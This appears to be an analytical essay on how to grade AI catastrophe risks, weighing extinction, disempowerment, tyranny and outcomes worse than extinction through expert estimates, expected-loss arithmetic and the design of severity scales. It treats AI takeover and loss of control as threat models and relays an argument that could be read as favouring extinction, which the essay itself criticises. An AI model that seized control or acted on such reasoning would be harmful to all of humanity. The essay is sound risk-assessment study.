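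The figures for Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei come from Axios, and those for Irving and Williams from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives Bengio's figure, which dates from 2023. Amodei's 25 per cent could include T and S, while Hinton's figure includes them only if every human dies. Amodei's number is therefore not evidence that he considers extinction more likely than Hinton does.

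These figures also come from people who were willing to speak publicly. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. In his interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. The organisers acknowledge that their sample is not representative, because they used their own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to take part.

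Reports often present estimates for extinction or disempowerment as estimates for extinction alone. Gizmodo described the 2023 survey as giving a 5 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity", which leaves out disempowerment. Scher and colleagues cite surveys to say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They have a reason to treat the two outcomes as close, since they argue that permanent disempowerment would plausibly lead to extinction. MacAskill thinks humans would probably survive a takeover. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, his upper estimate, then a 10 per cent chance of takeover means a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 8 per cent chance of an outcome with survivors, which could be as mild as D or as bad as S.

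Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for human researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing, and about a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is therefore not independent evidence for the estimate, and it does not reflect how much the researchers disagree.

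### How likely people think S is

People who write about s-risks mostly compare them with extinction without giving a number. Their comparisons differ, partly because the writers have different outcomes in mind.

- Yudkowsky, writing in 2017, thought outcomes much worse than death unlikely.
- Sotala and Gloor, in the same year, called s-risks about as probable as extinction, but they included s-risks in futures that are good on the whole.
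- DiGiovanni, in 2023, called the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. He gives two general reasons to expect them to be very improbable, which are that there is no direct evidence for them and that most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. Against this, he argues that technological progress may bring both space settlement and greater power to cause suffering.

All three are informal judgements, and some of the authors have worked for organisations that try to reduce s-risks. They may understand the subject better than most people, but they also chose to work on it because they find the danger plausible. Nothing like S has happened, so there is no track record to check the estimates against.

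Anyone estimating the chance of an AI outcome worse than extinction has to rely on guesses. For outcomes caused by an AI takeover, a person might start with a 10 per cent chance of takeover, then assume a one-in-ten chance that the AI creates vast numbers of minds in torment and a one-in-ten chance that no comparable happiness exists elsewhere. The result is 0.1 per cent. If both later chances were one in three, it would be about 1 per cent, and if both were one in a hundred, it would be 0.001 per cent. None of these inputs seems absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The calculation also leaves out causes that don't involve an AI takeover, such as cruel rulers.

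### The break-even weight

Suppose E has a probability of 10 per cent and S has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The good future is worth 100 and contains no suffering, so its value does not depend on the suffering weight, *w*. S contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness, which makes it worth −100*w*. The expected losses are:

- E: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- S: 0.001 × (100 + 100*w*) = 0.1 + 0.1*w*

The expected losses from S and E are equal when *w* is 99. At a weight of 1, the expected loss from S is 0.2, a fiftieth of the loss from E. At 10, the top of MacAskill's tentative range, it is 1.1. S becomes the larger danger only at a much higher weight than most people's survey answers imply. The exception is the survey in which people wanted, on average, roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before creating a new world, which is close to the break-even point.

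However, the break-even weight of 99 applies only if the good future contains no suffering. The good future used earlier had 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, so it was worth 100 at equal weights but only 10 at a weight of 10. At that weight, the expected loss from E is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the expected loss from S is 0.001 × 1,010 = 1.01. The break-even weight is therefore about 10 instead of 99, although the probabilities and S are the same. Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because one expects later generations to abolish suffering and the other expects them to reduce it to a twelfth of all experience.

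Expecting less from survival has a similar effect. If the average surviving future apart from S is worth 10 instead of 100, as MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing suggests, the expected loss from E is only 1. The break-even weight is then 9.9, even if that future contains no suffering.

The break-even weight also depends on how intense the suffering is. So far, the lives in S have been as far below zero as the good lives are above it. If they were 39 times as far below, which was the floor in the older health interviews, the break-even weight would be about 2.5. A person who used the public's average weight of about 1.5 for equally intense feelings would still find E the larger expected loss, but someone who used 4, the bottom of MacAskill's range, would not.

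### Which disagreement matters most

The formula for the break-even weight shows how the inputs combine. If E is *R* times as likely as S, and S contains *m* times as many units of suffering as the good future contains units of happiness, then

*w* = (*R* − 1) / *m*

The table keeps extinction at 10 per cent and varies the other two inputs.

| Probability of S | S a tenth as large (*m* = 0.1) | Same size (*m* = 1) | Ten times as large (*m* = 10) | A hundred times as large (*m* = 100) |
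|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 per cent | 990 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 per cent | 9,990 | 999 | 99.9 | 9.99 |
| 0.001 per cent | 99,990 | 9,999 | 999.9 | 99.99 |

Where the figure is below 1, S has the larger expected loss even for someone who counts suffering and happiness equally. Making S ten times less likely has almost the same effect as making it ten times smaller or giving suffering a tenth of the weight. The result therefore depends most on whichever input people disagree about most.

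People who accept a finite weight disagree fairly little about its size, since the estimates and survey averages discussed earlier run from about 1 to 100. Guesses about the probability of S vary more. They cover a thousandfold range in the takeover example, and someone who thought S a million times less likely than extinction would not be contradicting any evidence. Two people with weights of 4 and 10 therefore disagree much less than two people who put the probability of S at 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent.

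The size of S is even more uncertain. If tormented minds use a billionth of the computing capacity in Bostrom's estimate, and the good future uses all of that capacity for equally intense happiness, *m* is one billionth and the break-even weight is 99 billion. If the good future instead consists of the 10¹⁶ lives Bostrom expected on Earth alone, the same S contains 10²⁷ times as many years of experience as that future. S would then have a larger expected loss than extinction at any probability above about one in 10²⁸, even for someone who gave suffering no extra weight.

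This second comparison is unfair, however, because a civilisation that could build digital minds in torment could presumably build happy ones too, so the good future should include them. Assuming the same technology in both futures corrects this mistake, but we still don't know how much of the available capacity an AI or a dictator would devote to suffering. Nobody has measured anything that could narrow the estimates, so a very small probability multiplied by a very large *m* is a weak reason to act, even though the arithmetic is correct.

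Threshold and strict views have no break-even weight, because on those views the outcome worse than extinction (S) has the larger expected loss at any probability above zero. Extinction may not count as a loss at all. Moving from a weight of 10 to one of these views changes the comparison more than any plausible revision of the probabilities would.

### The same probabilities with different risks

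Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about the total risk. The expected losses below assume a 10 per cent chance of E, a 0.1 per cent chance of S, and no suffering in a good future.

| Suffering weight | From E | From S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 99 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 999 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The people in the first and last rows already share a forecast, so better forecasting would not settle their disagreement. The total in the last row is also larger than 100, the loss from certain extinction, so someone who uses that row's weight would rather accept certain extinction than this combination of risks. Nobody faces that choice, but it shows why "total risk" has no meaning until people say how bad each outcome is.

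People can also give the same P(doom) but mean different outcomes by it. The next table compares four people who all say 10 per cent. It uses a suffering weight of 10 and gives D a value of 1. The expected-deaths column counts only deaths in E, assuming a population of eight billion.

| What the 10 per cent consists of | Expected loss | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent E | 10 | 800 million |
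| 10 per cent D | 9.9 | None |
| 2 per cent E and 8 per cent D | 9.92 | 160 million |
| 9 per cent E and 1 per cent S | 20 | 720 million |

The first three people would agree almost exactly about the expected loss of humanity's potential, so combining E and D in one question does little harm when estimating that loss. But it seriously misleads anyone concerned mainly with the people now alive, because D kills nobody. The fourth person gives S a probability of only 1%, yet S accounts for more than half of the expected loss.

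T's uncertain rank makes little difference to these sums as long as the average life under it has a value near zero. A 1 per cent chance of T then contributes about 1, as does a 1 per cent chance of E. Someone estimating that risk would learn more from working out whether such a regime could last than from deciding whether it is slightly better or worse than extinction.

### What follows for priorities

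The outcome with the larger expected loss is not always the better one to work on, since some losses are easier to reduce. A project that cut the probability of extinction by a hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 per cent, would save 0.1 of expected value. A project that cut the probability of S by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, would save 0.01 + 0.01*w*. The second project is better at any weight above 9, even though S has the larger expected loss only at weights above 99.

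One of DiGiovanni's two reasons to think that such projects exist is that s-risks are neglected. Much less deliberate effort goes into preventing them than into preventing extinction, so the best opportunities are less likely to have been taken. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that people with other goals may already be doing the useful work. For instance, reducing political polarisation may lower s-risks, and many people work on it because they want better government. Neglect may also be a sign that researchers have considered a problem and found little they can do about it. Neglect is a better argument for getting the first few people to work on s-risks than for large budgets.

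His other reason is that avoiding the worst may be easier than full alignment. Reducing the chance of misalignment to near zero may require new ways of building AI or of understanding what goes on inside it. Preventing S might require only coarse control over an AI's preferences, such as making sure it does not want to carry out threats. DiGiovanni suggests that stopping malevolent people may also be easier than influencing AI, whose behavior might be harder to model. Blocking one cause might be enough to prevent a future of mass suffering, while a very good future needs many things to go right.

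There are several objections to this.

- The smaller problems have to be hard enough that other people won't solve them anyway, but easy enough that a few researchers can. DiGiovanni accepts the first condition.
- Blocking one cause of S leaves the others. The chance of S falls a great deal only if most of it comes from a cause that somebody can identify in advance.
- If S has a probability of 0.1 per cent, removing it completely is worth only 0.2 at a weight of 1. Cutting extinction from 10 to 9.8 per cent is worth the same. Someone with a low weight needs work on s-risks to be far easier, not just somewhat easier.
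- Effects on the distant future may be too hard to predict. DiGiovanni answers that people can aim at states that would last once the world entered them, or leave later generations better placed to act. He concedes that identifying the states that make s-risks more likely may still be very hard.

DiGiovanni also assumes that steering from the worst futures to a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than removing the suffering from a typical one. But a typical future can contribute more expected suffering if it is much more likely. In the example with 10 units of suffering in the good future, that future has a probability of 89.9 per cent and contributes about 9 units of expected suffering. S has 100 units but contributes only 0.1. S would have to contain about 90 times as much suffering for the two contributions to be equal. DiGiovanni answers that if no s-risk occurs, later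 generations will probably be willing and able to abolish severe suffering without our help. His case for putting S first therefore relies partly on optimism about typical futures.

Many measures affect several outcomes at once. Preventing extinction, for example, makes both S and a good future more likely. If the probability removed from extinction is split between a good future and S in their existing proportions, 899 to 1, preventing extinction is an improvement at any suffering weight below 899. Between 99 and 899, it is still an improvement even though S has a larger expected loss than extinction. If the good future contains suffering, this range is much narrower, from about 10 to just under 11 with the 110 and 10 units used earlier.

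Near misses, in which an AI's goal is almost right, create a sharper conflict. If partial progress on alignment halves the risk of extinction to 5 per cent but doubles the risk of S to 0.2 per cent, the benefit is 5 and the harm is 0.1 + 0.1*w*, so the work is worthwhile up to a weight of 49. Someone who thinks that alignment would also make an indifferent AI less likely to build suffering workers might expect the risk of S to fall, and would then favour the work at any weight. For this measure, finding out whether alignment raises or lowers the risk of S is more useful than agreeing on a weight.

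Other measures involve a tradeoff between the risks of extinction and tyranny. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. They acknowledge that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. If life in T is close to neutral, a person who cares mostly about lost potential should accept the agreement if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. If life in T were as far below zero as a good life is above it, the reduction would have to be more than twice the increase.

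## Four ways to build the scale

Calculating an expected loss requires a value for each outcome. The designer of a severity scale can assign those values, only rank the outcomes, or leave both to the reader. Four designs cover most of the options. The first grades outcomes by deaths and stops at extinction. The second adds a level above extinction for futures in which most lives are worse than no life at all. The third is a signed scale, which sets an empty future at 0 and places other futures above or below it. The fourth scores deaths, suffering and loss of control separately and never combines them into a ranking.

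| | Stops at extinction | Extra level | Signed scale (good future = 100) | Separate scores: deaths; suffering; lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Top grade | Second-highest grade | 0, or just below | 8 billion; none; total, if the dead count |
| D | Lowest grade | Below E | 1 | None; none; total |
| T | Depends on how many people the regime kills | Above or below E, depending on how bad life is | About −5 to 5 | The regime's killings; 10¹⁹ person-years; total for nearly everyone |
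| S | Top grade only if all humans die | Top grade | −100 at a suffering weight of 1, −1,000 at 10 | 0 to 8 billion; 10⁴⁵ years in the earlier example; depends on who survives |

### Stopping at extinction

People who disagree about much else can agree on what "all humans die" means, and a forecaster can estimate its probability without a theory of consciousness or an opinion about how bad life in T would be. Someone who thinks S is worse than E will usually still want to prevent E, so the endpoint is useful to them too. Turchin and Denkenberger also wanted a scale as simple as the one for hurricanes, which translates wind speeds into the damage householders can expect.

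The endpoint is hard to count because nobody would be left to do the counting, though people share an understanding of what the question means. The design also isn't neutral, because it gives D the lowest grade on the grounds that nobody dies in it, and could give the same grade to a version of S in which humans survive.

A designer could rename the top grade "extinction or worse", which would at least stop implying that nothing is worse than extinction. But an assessor would have to judge that a version of S with human survivors is worse than extinction to put it in that grade, and counting deaths was meant to avoid that judgement.

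### Adding a level above extinction

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance on grading the hazards of defence systems, requires each axis to "span the full range of outcomes which are considered possible". A designer who thinks S is possible therefore has an ordinary engineering reason to include it on the scale, even if it is very unlikely.

A named level also gives people a reason to ask about an outcome they would otherwise overlook. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that people who ask technology leaders for their P(doom) also ask for their "P(suffering)". None of the surveys discussed earlier would produce such a figure. But the essay defines the danger as large numbers of humans in lasting pain, so its question would not cover a version of S that contains only digital minds. A level meant to include S has to refer to minds in general.

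T is hard to place because the assessor would have to decide whether its average life falls just above or just below zero, which nobody can measure. The scale could reserve its top level for futures in which nearly everyone would judge nearly all the lives to be worse than no life at all. That level would include S but not T, though people who think T is far worse than E would object.

### A signed scale

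Only a signed scale shows that D is very close to E, or that S could be twice or a hundred times as far from the good future as E is. Health economists took the same step when they allowed negative values for some health states.

A signed scale also helps people find the source of a disagreement. An answer in the online Q&A *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering* describes David Althaus's distinction between two ratios. The "N-ratio" is a person's suffering weight, and the "E-ratio" is how much future happiness the person expects per unit of future suffering. If two people place the same future on opposite sides of zero, comparing their ratios will show whether they differ about ethics or about the forecast.

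The main drawback is that the scale gives almost no weight to the people now alive. If 100 stands for the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, and each of the eight billion deaths in E counts as the loss of one full life, those deaths lower E's value by 0.00008. Anyone who thinks extinction is terrible because of those deaths will find the scale useless. The numbers also look more precise than they are, because the size of S is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

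### Separate scores and no rank

Some incident trackers already score different harms separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, from physical injury to psychological harm, with five levels in each. The AI Incident Database, which supplies the reports, also has a scheme that gives each incident a single overall level. Its "severe" level covers both the deaths of a few people and serious disruption of civil liberties across a country. Grouping these harms was a judgment by whoever wrote the definition, and a reader who disagrees can't tell from the grade which one occurred.

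The case for not ranking outcomes at all starts with the fact that expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to decide how much suffering outweighs a death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and concedes that any such comparison involves many difficult judgements. A scale that reports only a separate score for each kind of harm lets readers apply their own weights and avoids presenting a disputed value as a finding. The Ministry of Defence guidance supports this indirectly, since it allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss only if they can all be expressed in common terms, such as money.

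Separate scores still allow some comparisons. If one outcome is at least as bad as another on every score and worse on one, it is worse whatever the weights. A version of S in which all humans die is worse than E by this test, because it has the same deaths, the same loss of control and far more suffering. E is also worse than D if the dead count as having lost control. T and E can't be ordered without weights, since E has more deaths and T has more suffering.

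Choosing the columns is a value judgement. None of the three scores here measures the loss of the good lives that extinction prevents, which matters most to Bostrom. Officials who have to divide a budget will rank the outcomes anyway, perhaps with less scrutiny than a published scale would get.

Separate scores can also understate an event that does moderate harm in many ways at once. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The ten test incidents included a wave of non-consensual deepfakes that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm from chatbots. Both of these scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither met the numerical definition of a 4 in any category, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. The scale had no rule for adding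 scores across categories. The two incidents qualified for escalation only because the criteria let assessors judge many small cases together.

Statisticians can combine separate scores into one number, but this does not settle which harm is worst. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, extended the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to cover several ratings at once and applied it to MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the highest values. These values measure how concentrated the ratings are, and Giudici and colleagues recommend only looking more closely at these categories when setting priorities.

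### What an average of levels hides

A designer might try to get distances between levels simply by numbering the levels and averaging the numbers. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the Delphi survey's results, does this on its horizontal axis. In its worked example, experts give a risk a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30 per cent of minor harm (2), 30 per cent of substantial harm (3), 15 per cent of severe harm (4) and 5 per cent of catastrophic harm (5). Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results gives an average severity of 2.55.

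The levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known distances between them. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security, points out that nobody knows whether an impact of 3 is five times as severe as an impact of 2. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) notes that one could relabel five ordered levels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. With those labels, the average in the example becomes 7.35.

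This would be harmless if relabelling left the risks in the same order, but it may change the order. Suppose risk A is certain to cause substantial harm, and risk B has a 60 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| | Average with levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with levels 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 3 | 7 |
| Risk B | 2.6 | 17 |

The chart's vertical axis shows the chance of substantial harm or worse, which is 100 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, so the chart would place A higher than B on both axes. In the survey, substantial physical harm means at most 99 casualties and catastrophic physical harm means more than a million deaths, so B would kill at least 400,000 people on average. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe, as MIT's other page does by default, would put B first.

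The actual results are compressed in the same way. The five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49, even though their chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8 to 21.5 per cent.

Adding a level above extinction hardly changes such an average. Suppose level 5 meant extinction, and the experts in the worked example moved 0.1 of the 5 percentage points they gave it to a new level 6. The average would rise from 2.55 to 2.551. But if extinction counts as a loss of 100 and the new outcome as a loss of 10,100, as in an earlier example, the same change adds 10 to the expected loss, as much as a 10 per cent chance of extinction would.

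Researchers in other fields have noticed the problem. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy safety report, multiplies ordinal ratings to rank possible failures. It acknowledges that averaging these ratings across raters is not justified, and that a larger product does not always mean a larger risk, particularly when a failure is severe but rare. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and proposes fully quantitative methods instead. That is good advice for financial losses, but a quantitative method for E and S needs the values that people dispute.

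Syiem and Velloso report that some researchers consider averages robust enough when they combine answers to several related questions, but that researchers largely agree a single rating shouldn't be treated this way. A severity level is a single rating, but the 21.5 per cent doesn't have this defect because it averages the experts' probabilities, which are real quantities.

Some risks can be ranked without knowing the distances between severity levels. If risk A is at least as likely as risk B to reach each level or higher, and more likely for at least one level, A has the higher average under any numerical labels that rise with severity. If neither risk meets this condition relative to the other, as in the table, the ranking depends on the distances, and a dashboard should show the full distributions instead of a single number.

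### Acting when people disagree about values

A signed scale needs a suffering weight, and whoever chooses it may be unsure which weight is right. A planner might give 60 per cent credence to a weight of 1, 30 per cent to a weight of 10 and 10 per cent to a weight of 999. As before, E has a probability of 10 per cent, S has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the good future contains no suffering. The expected loss from E is then 10 whichever weight is right, while the expected loss from S is 0.2, 1.1 or 100 respectively.

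The planner could act on the most credible view. E would then be 50 times as important as S, but the planner would ignore views with a combined credence of 40 per cent.

Averaging the losses, weighted by credence, takes every view into account. The average loss from S is 0.12 + 0.33 + 10 = 10.45, slightly more than the loss from E. Nearly all of the loss from S comes from the view the planner thinks least likely. A view that gives suffering infinite weight would determine the result at any credence above zero.

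This average also assumes that a unit of happiness is worth the same on all three views. The planner could just as well assume that a unit of suffering is worth the same and that the views differ over the value of happiness. Dividing each view's losses by its weight then gives averages of about 6.3 for E and 0.16 for S, which makes E far more important. The choice of which unit to hold fixed therefore reverses the answer, and the views themselves don't determine it.

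Another method treats the views as parties in a parliament, each with seats in proportion to its credence. The party that cares most about suffering would have a tenth of the seats. It could trade its votes on other matters for some funding for work on S, or for a promise to avoid measures that slightly reduce extinction but greatly increase S. This method needs no common unit, but it produces a budget and a list of compromises instead of a severity grade. It also leaves room for actions that look good on many views, which DiGiovanni favours.

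An institution that publishes a signed scale could instead show its results at several weights, such as 1, 10 and 100, so that readers can see which conclusions hold at all of them. NICE sets a more democratic precedent by taking its values for health states from interviews with the public, but people's answers in the surveys on happiness and suffering varied widely depending on the question asked.

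### How people may read the extra level

Putting a level above extinction does not make extinction acceptable, just as ranking death above injury does not make injuries acceptable, though some readers may take it that way. But the ranking does affect choices between risks. If extinction is scored as a loss of 100 and a worse outcome, S, as a loss of 200, someone who trusts those figures should accept an increase of up to two percentage points in the risk of extinction to reduce the risk of S by one percentage point. Somebody powerful might make such a trade based on a bad forecast.

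A commenter in the online discussion *S-risks fates worse than extinction* relays an argument that people who want to reduce suffering should work to prevent s-risks instead of making extinction more likely. According to the argument, the difference in suffering between a worst-case future and business as usual is probably much larger than the difference between business as usual and a future without humans. This may persuade the people most likely to draw the dangerous conclusion that they should promote extinction, but it leaves out how easy each aim would be to achieve.

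Designers can reduce the risk of misreading by attaching the same response to E and S. Turchin and Denkenberger already match each of their colours to a level of effort. If E and S were both matched to the greatest effort, adding S would not lower the priority of preventing E.

Publishing a level above extinction might also help people who make threats, because it would show them which outcome the scale's users fear most. But blackmailers hardly need a scale to learn that people fear torture, and a description of how victims fare doesn't include instructions for causing their suffering. Detailed accounts of methods are more dangerous, and a scale can leave them out.

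*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* welcomes the attention. It concedes that suffering risks are less likely than extinction but argues that pain moves powerful people more than death does, citing medieval nobles who paid for cathedrals because they feared hell. This is an analogy, not a test of how leaders respond to warnings about AI. One reader objected that s-risks are more speculative and that comparing them to hell makes them sound like religious prophecy. Another thought that religious associations might help persuade the Trump administration. The essay also tells readers not to end their own lives out of fear of such futures, and anyone presenting this level to the public would need to take similar care. A plain label such as "worse than extinction" seems safer than Bostrom's "hellish".

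### Which design for which use

Incident reports describe past events, and there will never be one about E. They work best with a separate score for each category and a rule for incidents that score moderately in several. They should also record signs that an incident could lead to something permanent. Gomez and colleagues make irreversibility a separate criterion and check whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the systems and restore society. They would also escalate some events before any harm occurs, including when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of its system. D could begin with such an event and no deaths, so a grade based only on casualties would miss it.

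Laws need thresholds that companies and courts can apply. California's SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU AI Act also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers could detect such breaches in their own data. A scale for regulation can therefore stop at a measurable threshold far below extinction. It would need a separate clause for permanent loss of control, because D and T might never reach the casualty threshold.

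Forecasting surveys should ask for the probabilities of E, D, T and S separately, or at least split the top level at extinction and add one above it. Experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and splitting the level would show whether they disagree about a million deaths or about extinction. Extra questions would add to the experts' workload, which already included rating up to 24 risks in two scenarios and the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. A short supplement on the worst outcomes would be more practical than a longer scale for every risk.

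Long-term research priorities depend on how far apart the outcomes are, so they need a signed scale. Researchers should publish the probabilities, the expected amounts of happiness and suffering, and the results at several weights. They should also list deaths among people alive today in a separate column, so that readers who care most about those people can still use the results.
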